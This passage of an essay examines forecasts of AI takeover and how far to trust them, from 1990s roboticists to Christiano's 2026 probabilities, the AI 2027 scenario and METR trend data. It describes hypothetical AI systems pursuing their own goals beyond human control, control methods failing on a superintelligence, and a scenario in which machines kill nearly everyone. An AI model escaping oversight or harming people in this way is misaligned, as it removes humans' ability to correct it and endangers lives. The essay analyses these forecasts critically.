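These writers had read the same work but did not all agree. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued publicly in 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and Christiano later took a position between them. Some support also comes from outside the circle. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on the neural networks that Moravec dismissed, and became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what they could do. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026)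 reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He had almost certainly heard Bostrom's arguments by 2023, so his view is only partly independent.

### Reading the predictions as religion

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, wrote the most detailed cultural criticism of the 1990s authors. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared Moravec, Kurzweil, Warwick and de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the world to end. Those ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and weak bodies, and they looked forward to a new world in which the faithful would receive perfect bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec, who hoped people would escape death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped roboticists win prestige and funding.

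Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more political argument in 2024. They traced the ambition to build general AI through transhumanism and the Extropians back to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, talk of a distant superintelligence makes the companies trying to build it look good and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

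The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the question with measurements, including those of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Likewise, a religious longing may explain why Moravec enjoyed extrapolating computer prices, but that would not make the prices wrong.

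An argument's origins can still be a reason to check it carefully, particularly where it depends on a conclusion feeling natural. If people predict superhuman AI because they hope to escape death, their dates should tend to fall just before they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The three roboticists don't fit the pattern well either. Moravec would be about 92 in 2040 and Warwick about 96 in 2050, while de Garis expected to die peacefully before the war he predicted began.

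Gebru and Torres are right that attention is limited, but that is an argument about priorities. Putting more effort into present harms could be wise even if a takeover were fairly likely, though it could be foolish if one were coming next year. The choice depends partly on how likely a takeover is, and the history of the idea doesn't establish that.

### What today's forecasts measure

In November 2026 Christiano gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals that nobody could stop, any more than one citizen could stop the American military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something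 like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put the risk at significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that he expects AI itself to accelerate progress.

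These numbers are roughly consistent with one another. A constant risk of 10 percent a year would add up to 27 percent over three years, so a 50 percent risk requires the annual risk to rise, and Christiano did say that much of the risk lay beyond the first year. The numbers also imply, though he did not say so, that superintelligence would have more than a 30 percent chance of taking over in the year it arrived. This follows if takeover requires superintelligence, because full speed means a one-third chance of superintelligence and more than a 10 percent chance of takeover.

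The two parts of this forecast have very different support. Measured trends are relevant to the one-third chance, though it goes well beyond them. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the 30 percent depends on Christiano's judgement of how such a system would behave and how well people could control it. He told Patel that no single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Experiments on present models make Christiano's judgement better informed than de Garis's was, but not much easier to test.

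The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, combines measurement and judgement in a similar way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and AI research soon afterwards. In one of its two endings, the machines kill nearly everyone around 2030. The project based the start of its timeline on METR's time horizons. In one version of the model, it then assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so every level of ability arrives within five years. At the end of 2025 the project published a new model, which put the full automation of programming about three years later.

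METR extrapolates a steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can do and does not forecast takeover. Its method resembles Moravec's, but he measured the computing power that a dollar buys, which is one ingredient of AI. METR measures what AI can do, which is a large improvement. However, METR has only a few years of data, while Moravec had almost a century. After Moravec wrote, the doubling time for computing per dollar lengthened from one year to about two and a half, which proved his more optimistic readers wrong. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lengthened by the same factor, to about nine months, AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours in mid-2031 instead of late 2028, a delay of less than three years.

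Expert surveys rely entirely on judgement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when the 2023 respondents were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. They probably hadn't thought much about the question, since the two 2023 dates are 69 years apart for nearly the same event. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

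| Forecast | What its authors measured | How they got from ability to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1990s | Computing per dollar | Economic argument and a story about space |
| Warwick, 1997 | Nothing | Comparison with animals, dependence on machines |
| De Garis, 1990 to 2001 | Hardware trends, votes at his lectures | Story modelled on past wars |
| METR, 2026 | Tasks that AI completes | No forecast of takeover |
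| AI Futures Project, 2025 | METR's trend, with assumed acceleration | Detailed scenario |
| Christiano, 2026 | Relies on trends others measured | Personal judgement, informed by experiments |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Nothing | Personal judgement |

### Where the weak step is

The middle column has improved a great deal since the 1990s, and the last column much less. People seem to be bad at this part of forecasting, though the evidence is informal. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one person's impressions from looking up many old technology predictions. Futurists were much better than educated opinion of their time at judging what would become possible, but they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee long-term effects on society. Whether machines take power is partly a social question, because it depends on what companies, governments and voters do.

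Modern forecasters also get more feedback, at least about AI's abilities. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about mid-2021, but none had done so when the magazine went to press. They could have anticipated this delay from Moravec's paradox. They also expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

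Surprises in both directions suggest that forecasters make large errors but don't consistently exaggerate. A forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus suggests the same. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of the tournament's 111 questions about AI progress had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of such questions had found only weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts of takeover have no comparable score and could hardly have one, since a takeover would happen at most once.

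Today's forecasts can also change when others report them, as Minsky's and Warwick's did. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) has an accurate headline, but Wells's subtitle attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". The closest sentence Wells quotes makes the weaker claim that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. A cause with a 30 percent chance can be the most likely one if every other cause is less likely, so anyone who scores Christiano's forecast in 2030 will need his own words rather than the subtitle.

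Short deadlines make Christiano's forecast easier to check than Moravec's, but the absence of a takeover would still be only weak evidence against it. Someone evenly split between Christiano's 10 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent should lower their confidence in Christiano only from 50 to 47 percent if November 2027 arrives without a takeover. The arrival of superintelligence is a better test. If he gives it a one-third chance and the sceptic gives it 1 percent, a year without it should lower that confidence from 50 to 40 percent. This applies only if companies have not slowed down in the meantime, because his forecast assumes full speed.
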